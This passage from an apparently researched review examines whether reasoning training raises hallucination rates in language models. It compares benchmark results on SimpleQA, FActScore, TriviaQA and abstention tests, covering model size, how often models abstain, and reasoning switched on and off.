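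The same collection lists SimpleQA accuracy for the GPT-4.1 family, which had no reasoning training. GPT-4.1 scored 41.6%, GPT-4.1 mini 16.8% and GPT-4.1 nano 7.6%. Two reasoning models from the same month scored slightly higher than their closest counterparts, with 49.4% for o3 against GPT-4.1 and 20.2% for o4-mini against GPT-4.1 mini. These scores give no sign that reasoning training made o4-mini forget facts. Guess shares can't be compared because there are no published SimpleQA error rates for GPT-4.1.

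### Errors in biographies and other long answers

OpenAI also tested longer answers, which give a model more freedom to choose what to say. For FActScore, the model writes biographies of notable people. For LongFact, it writes detailed answers about either specific "objects", such as people and places, or broad concepts. OpenAI used o3 to list the factual claims in each answer, then used further runs of o3 with web search to check those claims in batches of ten. The error rate is the share of claims that are false, not the share of questions answered wrongly.

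OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives these results for answers written without search:

| Model | Size in its family | Reasoning training | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | large | no | 0.7% | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | small | no | 1.1% | 1.8% | 10.9% |
| o3 | large | yes | 5.2% | 6.8% | 23.5% |
| o4-mini | small | yes | 3.0% | 8.9% | 38.7% |
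| GPT-5 | large | yes | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | small | yes | 0.7% | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | smallest | yes | 1.0% | 2.8% | 7.3% |

The first four rows resemble the four-model design for separating size from training. In biographies, the small model's error rate was 1.6 times the large one's, both without reasoning training (10.9% against 6.7%) and with it (38.7% against 23.5%). At both sizes, the reasoning model's error rate was about 3.5 times that of the model without reasoning training. In these figures, the difference in training mattered more than the difference in size. The two effects multiplied, with no sign that reasoning training was especially harmful to small models.

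That result is limited evidence. OpenAI has not said whether o3 and GPT-4.1, or o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini, share a base model or a size, so the factor of 3.5 includes every other difference between the families. The pattern is also less regular on LongFact, where o4-mini made fewer errors than o3 on concepts but more on objects. Questions about concepts probably depend less on rare facts, so a small model would be at less of a disadvantage.

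In long answers, the error rate also depends on how many claims a model makes. A biography with ten well-known facts may contain no errors. If another model adds twenty obscure details and gets half of them wrong, a third of its claims are false, even if both models have stored the same facts. OpenAI had observed that o3 tends to make more claims, but it did not publish the number of claims per biography. The factor of 3.5 may therefore partly reflect how much detail the models attempted, which is a difference in behaviour and not in stored facts.

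Results from a separate set of runs of the same tests, reported in the GPT-5 system card, closely match these. The error rate in biographies was 24.2% for o3 and 37.7% for o4-mini, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training. With web search, the rate was 5.7% for o3 and 5.1% for o4-mini. Search removed the small model's disadvantage, as would be expected if that disadvantage came from missing facts.

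The three GPT-5 models are also reasoning models, but they all made fewer errors than o3 or o4-mini when writing biographies without search. GPT-5 mini's error rate was 3.5%, a third of the rate for GPT-4.1 mini, which has no reasoning training, and less than a tenth of o4-mini's. A small reasoning model can therefore write biographies from memory with few false claims, although this rate doesn't measure how much GPT-5 mini left out to avoid errors.

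## The same base model before and after reasoning training

OpenAI's figures cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training because its base models are secret. Developers of open models often publish both the starting and finished models, so anyone can ask them the same questions. Two papers made this comparison in May 2025, and they disagree about DeepSeek-R1, the best-known open reasoning model of the time. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that R1 answered more factual questions correctly than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (also titled *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*), found that R1 hallucinated more.

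### Three kinds of reasoning training

Yao and colleagues sorted reasoning models into three groups by training method: imitation followed by reinforcement learning (the full pipeline), reinforcement learning alone, and imitation alone. Researchers call it "distillation" when a model imitates the reasoning of a larger one.

Each model answered SimpleQA and 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, an older and much easier set. TriviaQA supplies a text with each question, but the researchers left it out so the models had to rely on memory. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers.

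| Reasoning training | Counterpart → reasoning model | Parameters | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 9 billion | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| | GLM-4-32B → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 32 billion | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 7 billion | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
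| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 7 billion | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Imitation alone | Llama 3.1 8B → distilled | 8 billion | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B → distilled | 14 billion | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → distilled | 32 billion | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
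| | Llama 3.3 70B → distilled | 70 billion | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

Accuracy rose on both tests in every full-pipeline pair, including a fourth that compares Qwen3-32B with its reasoning on and off. When only one method was used, average accuracy over the two tests fell in every pair. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full pipeline generally reduces hallucination and that incomplete pipelines increase it.

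The evidence that the full pipeline helps is weaker than the table suggests. The raw base model of DeepSeek's R1 was too expensive for the researchers to run, so they compared R1 with V3, a chat model built on the same base. They also compared GLM-4-Z1-9B with a chat model, because its developer had not released the base model. Only the 32-billion-parameter GLM pair compares a full-pipeline model with its raw starting point. The gain of 0.6 points on SimpleQA is about 26 of 4,326 questions, which could be chance, though the 2.7-point gain on TriviaQA is harder to attribute to chance.

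The order of the training stages is not the only difference between the groups. Companies use the full pipeline for their flagship models, while several of the other models are research models that may have had little training outside mathematics. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control the training data or the length of training because they used models that others had released.

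R1 also recalled facts better than V3 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues report that V3 got 43.0% right and R1 51.3% when asked for just the answer. When told to recall related facts first, each got 56.9%. R1 therefore probably holds no more facts than V3, but it is better at finding them without that instruction.

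Imitation seems to pass on less of this skill. Zhang and colleagues also tested 32-billion Qwen2.5 models on the meanings of medical codes, such as 57.95, the code for replacing a urinary catheter. The distilled model got 37.5% right, about the same as the ordinary chat model's 37.9%. Another reasoning model from the same series got 48.2%. The questions were multiple-choice, so a greater willingness to answer cannot explain the difference.

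### Whether small models lose more

The two Llama pairs come close to the four-model design for separating the effects of size and training. DeepSeek trained both reasoning models to imitate R1, and one has almost nine times as many parameters as the other.

After reasoning training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on SimpleQA fell by 3.3 points and the 70-billion-parameter model's fell by 5.0. The small model had a lower score to begin with, so it lost a larger share of its correct answers, 46% compared with 23% for the large model. On TriviaQA, the small model lost 16 points, a quarter of its correct answers, while the large model gained 1.1 points.

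The other incomplete pipelines show a similar pattern. Averaged over the two tests, the three pairs with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost about 10 to 17 points, and the five larger pairs lost less than 5. But with the full pipeline, the 9-billion and 32-billion GLM models gained about equally. When reasoning training harms recall, it therefore seems to harm small models more, although no two of the reinforcement-learning pairs used the same recipe.

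For rare facts, size still matters more than reasoning training. On SimpleQA, the large Llama led the small one by 14.7 points before training and 13.0 after, and training lowered neither model's score by more than 5 points. On TriviaQA, however, training lowered the small model's score by 16 points, more than the 10.9-point gap between the two models beforehand.

The Llama pairs may not start from the same stage of training. Yao and colleagues label both starting models as base models. But *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions they should not answer, describes Llama 3.3 70B as instruction-tuned, meaning it had already been trained for chat. If the small model had not, part of its larger loss may be unrelated to its size.

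Losing recall does not necessarily cause many more false answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions the small Llama failed to answer correctly rose from 92.8% to 96.1%. If its guess share stayed the same, its error rate would rise by less than 4% in relative terms, because the model already lacked nearly all of these facts. On TriviaQA, the share it failed to answer correctly rose from 36.8% to 52.8%, which under the same assumption would raise the error rate by 43% in relative terms. Reasoning training could therefore make a small model noticeably worse on fairly common facts without raising its guess share.

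That calculation needs the guess share, which the paper doesn't report. Part of the lost accuracy could even come from the reasoning model declining more questions than its base model, which can lower both its accuracy and its error rate. The researchers gave the raw base models three answered examples to show them the format, and seeing those answers may have made the models less likely to decline.

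### What goes wrong in the reasoning

Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to look for two faults in the reasoning behind wrong answers from one model of each kind. In "flaw repetition", the model keeps rewording the same mistaken idea. In "think-answer mismatch", its final answer differs from the one its reasoning reached.

| Model | Reasoning training | Repetition, SimpleQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
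|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | both | 5.6% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | reinforcement learning alone | 17.8% | 4.6% | 14.7% | 4.3% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | imitation alone | 9.7% | 1.0% | 17.9% | 1.7% |

Both faults are more common in DeepMath-Zero than in the full-pipeline model, but they account for at most 22% of its wrong answers on SimpleQA. Many of its other errors may come from missing facts. The ordinary Qwen models showed neither fault, but this is limited evidence because they write no long chain of thought to repeat or contradict.

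In one example, DeepMath-Zero was asked what Daemon Targaryen tells Rhaenyra about fear in the television series *House of the Dragon*. It kept rewriting a line that begins "Life is a game of fear" and never gave a final answer. This is a failure but not a hallucination, because the model did not give the user a false answer. Some of DeepMath-Zero's drop in accuracy may therefore reflect missing answers rather than hallucinations.

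In another example, a distilled Qwen model was asked who founded the jazz band the Red Hot Peppers. In its reasoning, it chose Freddie Keppard but wrote that it was "not entirely confident". Its answer named Fred Hager and expressed no doubt. (The paper lists Keppard as correct, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.) For the training explanation, the loss of expressed doubt matters more than the change of name.

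Zhang and colleagues found something similar in 40 wrong answers from the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 80% of them, the model wrote words such as "wait", as if correcting itself, but kept its first answer. In the rest, it went through several answers and ended with a wrong one. The researchers suggest that a model trained by imitation learns to write what looks like self-correction without learning to abandon a bad idea. The examples fit that explanation, but the researchers read only wrong answers, so they can't tell how often the same habit precedes a right one.

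#### Calibration and hidden states

Yao and colleagues also measured how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of replies that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 14.6 to 12.0 points in the 32-billion-parameter GLM pair. It rose from 11.4 to 15.6 points in DeepMath-Zero, from 11.0 to 18.3 in Qwen3-14B, and from 11.2 to 12.7 in the distilled Qwen 14B.

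Qwen3-14B answered slightly more TriviaQA questions correctly than its base model, but its confidence became less reliable. The distilled Qwen 14B was almost as well calibrated as the full-pipeline GLM model, so the three kinds of training differ less clearly in these results than the paper suggests.

A model might still hold information about its uncertainty that its answers don't show. To look for this, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes as it processes a question) to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. According to the paper, the probe's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 47.2% after imitation in Llama 8B and rose from 68.1% to 70.8% in the GLM pair. Yao and colleagues conclude that the incomplete pipelines partly erase the information.

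The published figures do not support that conclusion. Nine of the ten probe scores are identical to the same models' accuracy on TriviaQA, so the table appears to repeat those results instead of reporting the probe's scores. The 15.5% score for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero also makes no sense for a probe. That model answered 15.5% of the questions correctly, so a probe that always predicted that the model would be wrong would have scored 84.5%.

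*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) provides better evidence. It tested whether the probabilities a model gives to its own words can identify its hallucinations. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, one measure based on these probabilities scored 74 for the ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model and 47 for the distilled model of the same size. Asking the ordinary model to reason before answering lowered its score only to 72, so written reasoning alone did not remove the signal. These scores come from one set of questions and from the models' outputs, and the hidden states might still contain more information about hallucinations.

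Yao and colleagues also considered whether training had changed the models' parameters so much that it erased facts. On average, DeepMath-Zero's parameters changed about 1/290 as much as GLM-4-Z1-32B's, yet DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA and the GLM model gained almost 3. The average is a crude measure, because changes to a few important parameters could do a lot of damage. Still, DeepMath-Zero seems more likely to have kept most of its facts and failed to produce them than to have lost them in training.

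### The pairs that hallucinated more

Besides the three pairs of ordinary and distilled Qwen models described earlier, Li and Ng compared Llama 8B with its distilled version, DeepSeek-V3 with R1, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model with QwQ-32B, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

The three tests were TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval-QA. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common false answers, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. For both, a language model judges whether each answer is truthful. HaluEval-QA has 10,000 questions with two candidate answers each, and the model being tested has to choose the correct one.

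Li and Ng report much more hallucination after reasoning training on all three tests. Their scores for three of the pairs give these shares of untruthful or wrong answers:

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → distilled | 63% → 93% | 62% → 88% | 68% → 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → distilled | 74% → 91% | 63% → 85% | 88% → 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 47% → 55% | 29% → 48% | 41% → 49% |

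The small models mostly got worse by more points than R1 did, but their training also differed, since they only imitated R1's reasoning. Among the distilled Qwen models, the rate on TruthfulQA was 93% at 7 billion parameters, 82% at 14 billion and 80% at 32 billion. On HaluEval-QA, it was 88%, 75% and 67% at the same sizes. Size may explain only part of the improvement on TruthfulQA, because most of it comes between 7 and 14 billion, where DeepSeek also switched from a mathematics version of Qwen to the general one.

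The small models' results on HaluEval-QA are also suspiciously bad. The distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen was wrong 88% of the time, whereas choosing at random between two answers would be wrong 50% of the time. A lack of knowledge alone can't explain results worse than chance. Either the false candidates were unusually convincing, or many replies counted as wrong for another reason, such as not putting the answer between the required tags. In the second case, part of the increase in errors reflects a failure to follow the format.

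To find out why R1 did worse than V3, Li and Ng read 200 randomly chosen HaluEval-QA questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not. Most often, R1's reasoning contained a mistake that led to the wrong answer. The next most common problem was that the reasoning was correct but the final answer didn't match it. In other cases, R1 reached the right answer but abandoned it after further reasoning, or its output was incomplete or did not match the reference answer.

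This classification shows where the errors appeared but not what caused them. For example, a wrong date stored in a model's parameters counts as a reasoning mistake if the model writes it down while reasoning. The sample also leaves out questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so it cannot show how often reasoning corrected an error.

Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer, and propose a training method that also checks each step. They argue that a model that rarely solves a problem rarely receives a useful signal. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, the noise in the signal is about ten times the signal's average size; at 50%, the two are equal. Training must also keep the model's answers varied so that it can find the rewarded ones, but this variety makes false statements more likely. A model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no signal to change it.

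The argument might apply especially to small models, since they solve fewer problems. But it is about reinforcement learning, and four of the six reasoning models in the comparison learned by imitation alone. Those four include the reasoning models in the Qwen 7B and Llama 8B pairs, so the large increases in those pairs need a different explanation.

### Why the papers disagree about DeepSeek-R1

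Yao and colleagues measured how often R1 was right on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, while Li and Ng measured how often it was wrong on other tests. Both rates can go up if a model abstains less often.

On SimpleQA, V3 failed to answer 76.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.5% for R1. R1 had a lower error rate only if its guess share, the fraction of these questions it answered wrongly instead of abstaining, was less than about 1.07 times V3's. For example, if V3's guess share was 80%, R1 would have made more errors than V3 with any guess share above about 85%. The SimpleQA grader marks abstentions separately, but Yao and colleagues published only accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether R1 hallucinated less.

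This is a practical problem because at least one model in their table, the distilled Qwen 14B, does abstain on SimpleQA. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* found that when this model reasoned for longer, 88.8% of the replies that stopped being hallucinations became abstentions.

But abstention can't explain the whole disagreement, because HaluEval-QA makes the model choose between two answers. R1 was wrong on 48% of the questions, close to chance, compared with 29% for V3. The tests also require different skills, and R1 may be good at remembering obscure prizewinners but still fall for common misconceptions. SimpleQA is the more relevant test for the question about o4-mini.

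Evidence from long answers supports Li and Ng. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested models on six sets of prompts that call for detailed factual replies. R1's hallucination rate was on average 10 percentage points higher than V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B's. Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning focused on mathematics and code neglects factual accuracy, but these comparisons did not test the cause.

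Most plausibly, R1 recalls more facts than V3 and also states more falsehoods. o3 did both compared with o1. Comparing how often V3 and R1 abstain on the same SimpleQA questions would test this directly. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Yao, describes the effect of the full pipeline as still under debate.

### Pairs with abstention measured

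*AbstentionBench* compared two chat models with reasoning models built on them: Llama 3.3 70B with its distilled version, and Qwen2.5 32B with s1.1. Reasoning training made both less likely to abstain when they should, even in subjects the training had covered. s1.1 was more accurate than Qwen2.5 32B on reasoning problems. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), abstention fell by an average of 24% across 20 sets of questions.

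The Llama pair also appears in the table from Yao and colleagues, where accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 21.9% to 16.9% after reasoning training. If the model also abstained less on SimpleQA, both changes raised its error rate. That is some of the best evidence that reasoning training can make a known model fabricate. But *AbstentionBench* mainly uses questions that nobody could answer as asked, and a model could handle those badly but still recognize that it doesn't know someone's birthday.

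The models in both pairs are also fairly large, and their reasoning training used imitation, so these comparisons can't show whether small models lose more of their caution or whether reinforcement learning has the same effect. Research published in 2026 has not answered these questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, from September, still relies on the same two pairs for the size of the drop.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measured abstention on a much larger scale, though without exact before-and-after pairs. Jung and Gonen combined parts of real names and technical terms to create more than 60,000 names and terms that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash". Every substantive answer is false, so the hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers instead of abstaining. Gemma 3 12B, for example, placed the Delta Air crash in North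 Tarrytown, New York.

When asked what invented terms meant, the distilled Qwen 32B made up an answer 67% of the time, compared with 11% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B chat model. This fits the training explanation, but the models also differ in size. Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, made up an answer 87% of the time. Some of the most cautious models also declined more often when the terms were real and common, so their low rates of made-up answers partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

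Larger models sometimes invented meanings more often than smaller ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model invented a meaning for 51% of the terms, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-parameter one. In the Qwen3 family, the rate fell from 23% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8% at 14 billion, then rose to 14% at 32 billion. Jung and Gonen found that a model's abstention rate on invented terms and names predicted its abstention rate on rare real ones fairly well, with a correlation of 0.78. If the Llama result also holds for rare facts, a small model's errors on them come from how little it knows rather than from a greater tendency to guess.

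## The same model with reasoning switched on and off

Some reasoning models are *hybrids*, which can either write a chain of thought before answering or answer straight away, depending on a setting or a marker in the prompt. Comparing the two modes tests the effect of writing a chain of thought, but not the effect of reasoning training, because the model has had that training in both modes.

Switching reasoning on and off tests one version of the training explanation. Yona and colleagues argue that the chain of thought itself leads a model to answer when it should abstain. If they are right, turning reasoning on should usually raise the guess share.

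### Six models on SimpleQA

James Xu Zhao, Bryan Hooi and See-Kiong Ng, who wrote *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked six models the same 800 SimpleQA questions with reasoning on and off. Reasoning can't be turned off completely in the GPT-5 models, so "off" for them means minimal effort, at which they wrote no reasoning in this test. For the four commercial models, "on" means low effort or a small reasoning budget. The guess shares are calculated from the other two columns.

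| Model | Accuracy, off → on | Error rate, off → on | Guess share, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 80% → 31% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 51% → 34% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 97% → 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 33% → 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 49% → 62% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 31% → 25% |

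With reasoning on, the guess share fell in four of the six models, including the three that are clearly small. Qwen3-8B made less than half as many errors because it declined to answer more often. It recalled no more facts, giving 26 right answers compared with 30 with reasoning off.

This depended largely on the wording of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". When they left that instruction out, Qwen3-8B's error rate with reasoning on rose above 90%. So reasoning may have helped the model follow an instruction to be cautious, but it didn't make the model cautious by itself.

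GPT-5 mini received no such instruction, because it declined more than 80% of the questions when given one. At minimal reasoning effort, it guessed about as readily as o4-mini did in OpenAI's tests. With a little reasoning, its guess share fell by almost half. Whatever OpenAI did to make its newer small models abstain seems to work mainly when they reason.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answered about 29 more out of every 100 questions with reasoning on. Its right answers rose by about 10 and its wrong answers by about 19. Claude Sonnet 4 also guessed more with reasoning on, but its prompts for the two modes differed. The reasoning prompt included an instruction to use the whole reasoning budget, which may have encouraged the model to answer.

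Reasoning helped much more on FRAMES, a test whose questions combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 15% to 65%, and accuracy roughly doubled for both Qwen3 models. Reasoning evidently helped the small models connect facts they already had, but it didn't give them more of the rare facts tested in SimpleQA.

### Nine models on Korean facts

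*KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, each with reasoning on and off, on 938 questions about Korean culture, from history and literature to television shows. Six of the models are from the Qwen3 family, which makes it the best series for studying the effect of size. Each score is the average of three runs.

| Model | Accuracy, off → on | Error rate, off → on | Guess share, off → on |
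|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.8% → 0.8% | 98.4% → 97.8% | 99% → 99% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.6% → 2.4% | 97.7% → 95.9% | 99% → 98% |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.2% → 4.9% | 95.9% → 93.5% | 99% → 98% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.3% → 7.8% | 94.0% → 89.2% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9.0% → 12.0% | 89.9% → 85.6% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.5% → 12.5% | 88.5% → 86.5% | 99% → 99% |
| EXAONE 4.0 1.2B | 1.6% → 1.4% | 93.7% → 97.4% | 95% → 99% |
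| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 17.2% → 16.1% | 81.6% → 83.0% | 99% → 99% |
| HCX SEED 14B | 31.6% → 34.0% | 62.3% → 64.4% | 91% → 98% |

The Qwen3 models almost always answered instead of abstaining, with or without reasoning. This is partly because the strict grader counts a false claim that no record exists as an error, not as an abstention. Reasoning lowered the models' error rates by less than 5 points, as they gave more right answers and abstained slightly more often.

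With reasoning on, the two Korean-built families, EXAONE and HCX, became slightly more likely to guess. The change was much larger for HCX SEED 14B when Ko and colleagues translated the questions into English, its weaker language. Turning reasoning on raised its share of correct answers from 8.5% to 15.3%, but it also cut the share of questions it declined from 44.9% to 0.6%, so its error rate rose from 47% to 84%.

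Ko and colleagues present this as a benefit, because reasoning brought out knowledge that the model had failed to express in English and reduced excessive refusals. But with reasoning on, the model answered 44 more questions in every 100 and got only about 7 more right. The version without reasoning was safer for a user who can't check the answers, because it refused more often.

The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Reasoning narrowed the average gap between confidence and accuracy in Qwen3 8B from 90 points to 77, and widened it in EXAONE 32B from 68 to 77. Even after reasoning, these models were confident in most of their wrong answers.

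### What happens when models reason for longer

Zhao and colleagues also varied how long 14 reasoning models thought before answering. They adjusted the effort setting or reasoning budget if a model had one. Otherwise, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking.

More reasoning rarely improved accuracy and often increased errors. Accuracy improved mainly in two Gemini 2.5 models, whose smallest reasoning budget had cut them off before they reached an answer. From the lowest to the highest reasoning effort, the error rate on SimpleQA rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell by about 4 points for Grok-3 mini and 12 for the distilled Qwen 14B.

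o4-mini was one of the 14 models. At high effort it wrote more than eight times as much reasoning as at low effort, yet neither its accuracy nor its error rate showed a consistent trend. The length of its reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain its fabrications. The test can't rule out that reasoning at all contributes, because o4-mini reasons even at its lowest setting.

The changes in other models came mainly from how often they abstained. When accuracy stays flat, extra errors can only come from questions the model used to decline. In gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA came from such questions. Where errors fell, the model had usually started to abstain instead, which accounted for 93% of the errors that disappeared in Grok-3 mini.

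The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests one way longer thinking can produce a guess. When asked about an award from an AI association, the model first wrote "maybe in 2005". It then mentioned sources it could not consult, such as the recipient's CV, and wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the same wrong year. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

They also found that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But the reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answers probably appeared later in absolute terms. At high effort, the model apparently kept reasoning for much longer after mentioning an answer, rather than settling on one sooner.

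By contrast, asking a model the same question 15 times and taking the most common response reduced errors in all five models Zhao and colleagues tested, by 8 points in GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 in the distilled Qwen 14B. Most of the avoided errors became abstentions, probably because a model's guesses vary between attempts, while "I don't know" is always the same reply and so can be the most common one.

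#### A limit on what reasoning can add

Reasoning can't create information about an arbitrary fact. Zhao and colleagues make this precise for a question with m equally likely answers. If the trained model holds I bits of information about the right one, then however long it reasons,

share of questions not answered correctly ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ m.

For a birthday, m is 365 and log₂ m is about 8.5, so a model with no information about the date must fail at least 88% of the time. This bound is loose, since random guessing fails 99.7% of the time. With 4 bits of information about the date, the bound drops to 41%.

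The formula counts abstentions as failures, so it doesn't predict how many false answers a model will give. It is also compatible with reasoning improving recall, because I measures all the information the parameters hold about the answer, including what the model can't produce when it answers immediately.

### How reasoning helps a model find a fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) indicates that large models hold many such facts. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the missing detail and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the missing detail, without reasoning. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article. Two of these reversed the question, for example by asking which band played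 its first gig at a certain club instead of where Oasis played its first gig.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. In models built for reasoning, switching it on recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most a fifth of those they hadn't stored.

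Reasoning helped most with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read articles but could directly recall only 63% of those. Reasoning raised the recall rate by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for facts from the most-read articles.

These results qualify the capacity explanation, because when a large model answers wrongly, it often still holds the fact. They probably overstate how common this is, because a paragraph of context may help a model guess a detail, and because Wikipedia facts are more prominent than many of the facts in SimpleQA. To limit guessing, Calderon and colleagues tried to choose details that are hard to guess, and they counted a fact as recalled only if the model could answer all four questions.

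#### Extra computation and related facts

Gekhman and colleagues studied how reasoning helps a model recall a fact when the question doesn't require working anything out. On a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 20.6% right with reasoning off and about 28% with it on. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, it still got 26.2% right.

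Much of the gain therefore didn't depend on what the model wrote. With reasoning off, for instance, it gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the right year after its own reasoning and after the repeated filler, but not after a single "Let me think." Adding more filler helped only up to about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and performance declined beyond that.

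The content of the reasoning also matters, especially when a model gets several attempts. With reasoning off, Gemini named the wrong man when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. When the researchers turned reasoning off again and supplied the facts from that list, except the one that gave away the answer, Gemini still answered correctly.

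This method can reduce accuracy when the related facts are false. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts in 100 chains of thought per question. When every fact in a chain was correct, Gemini's final answer was right 41% of the time, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

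This might affect a small model more, because it has fewer true facts to write down before it answers. Nobody has shown that size makes a difference here, since the experiment used only one model.

### Whether the effect depends on size

In the Qwen3 family, switching reasoning on did not improve the 0.6-billion-parameter model's recall of Korean facts. It raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3 points in the models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and by 2 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. Reasoning increased the number of right answers by about half at 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and by a fifth at 32 billion.

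A very small model has stored few facts that reasoning could help it recall. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had not stored 85% of the facts they tested, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. More capable models can recall more of their facts without reasoning, so they need it less. Among the three models that Gekhman and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B had the largest relative gain from reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable, had the smallest.

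*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* also found little benefit at the smallest size. On TriviaQA, reasoning raised the score of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model from 11.8% to 12.7%, a 7-billion model from 41.4% to 55.1%, and gpt-oss-20b from 45.2% to 60.1%. However, the three models come from different developers, and not all of them are hybrids. The researchers turned reasoning off by forcing an empty chain of thought, which may have lowered the no-reasoning scores.

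The size at which reasoning starts to help depends on how rare the facts are. With reasoning on, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models became more accurate on Korean facts but not on SimpleQA. Yao and colleagues found that reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on SimpleQA from 5.8% to 6.7%, or about 39 more right answers out of 4,326. Gains this small can reduce a small model's errors only slightly, so reasoning affects its error rate mostly by changing how often it abstains.

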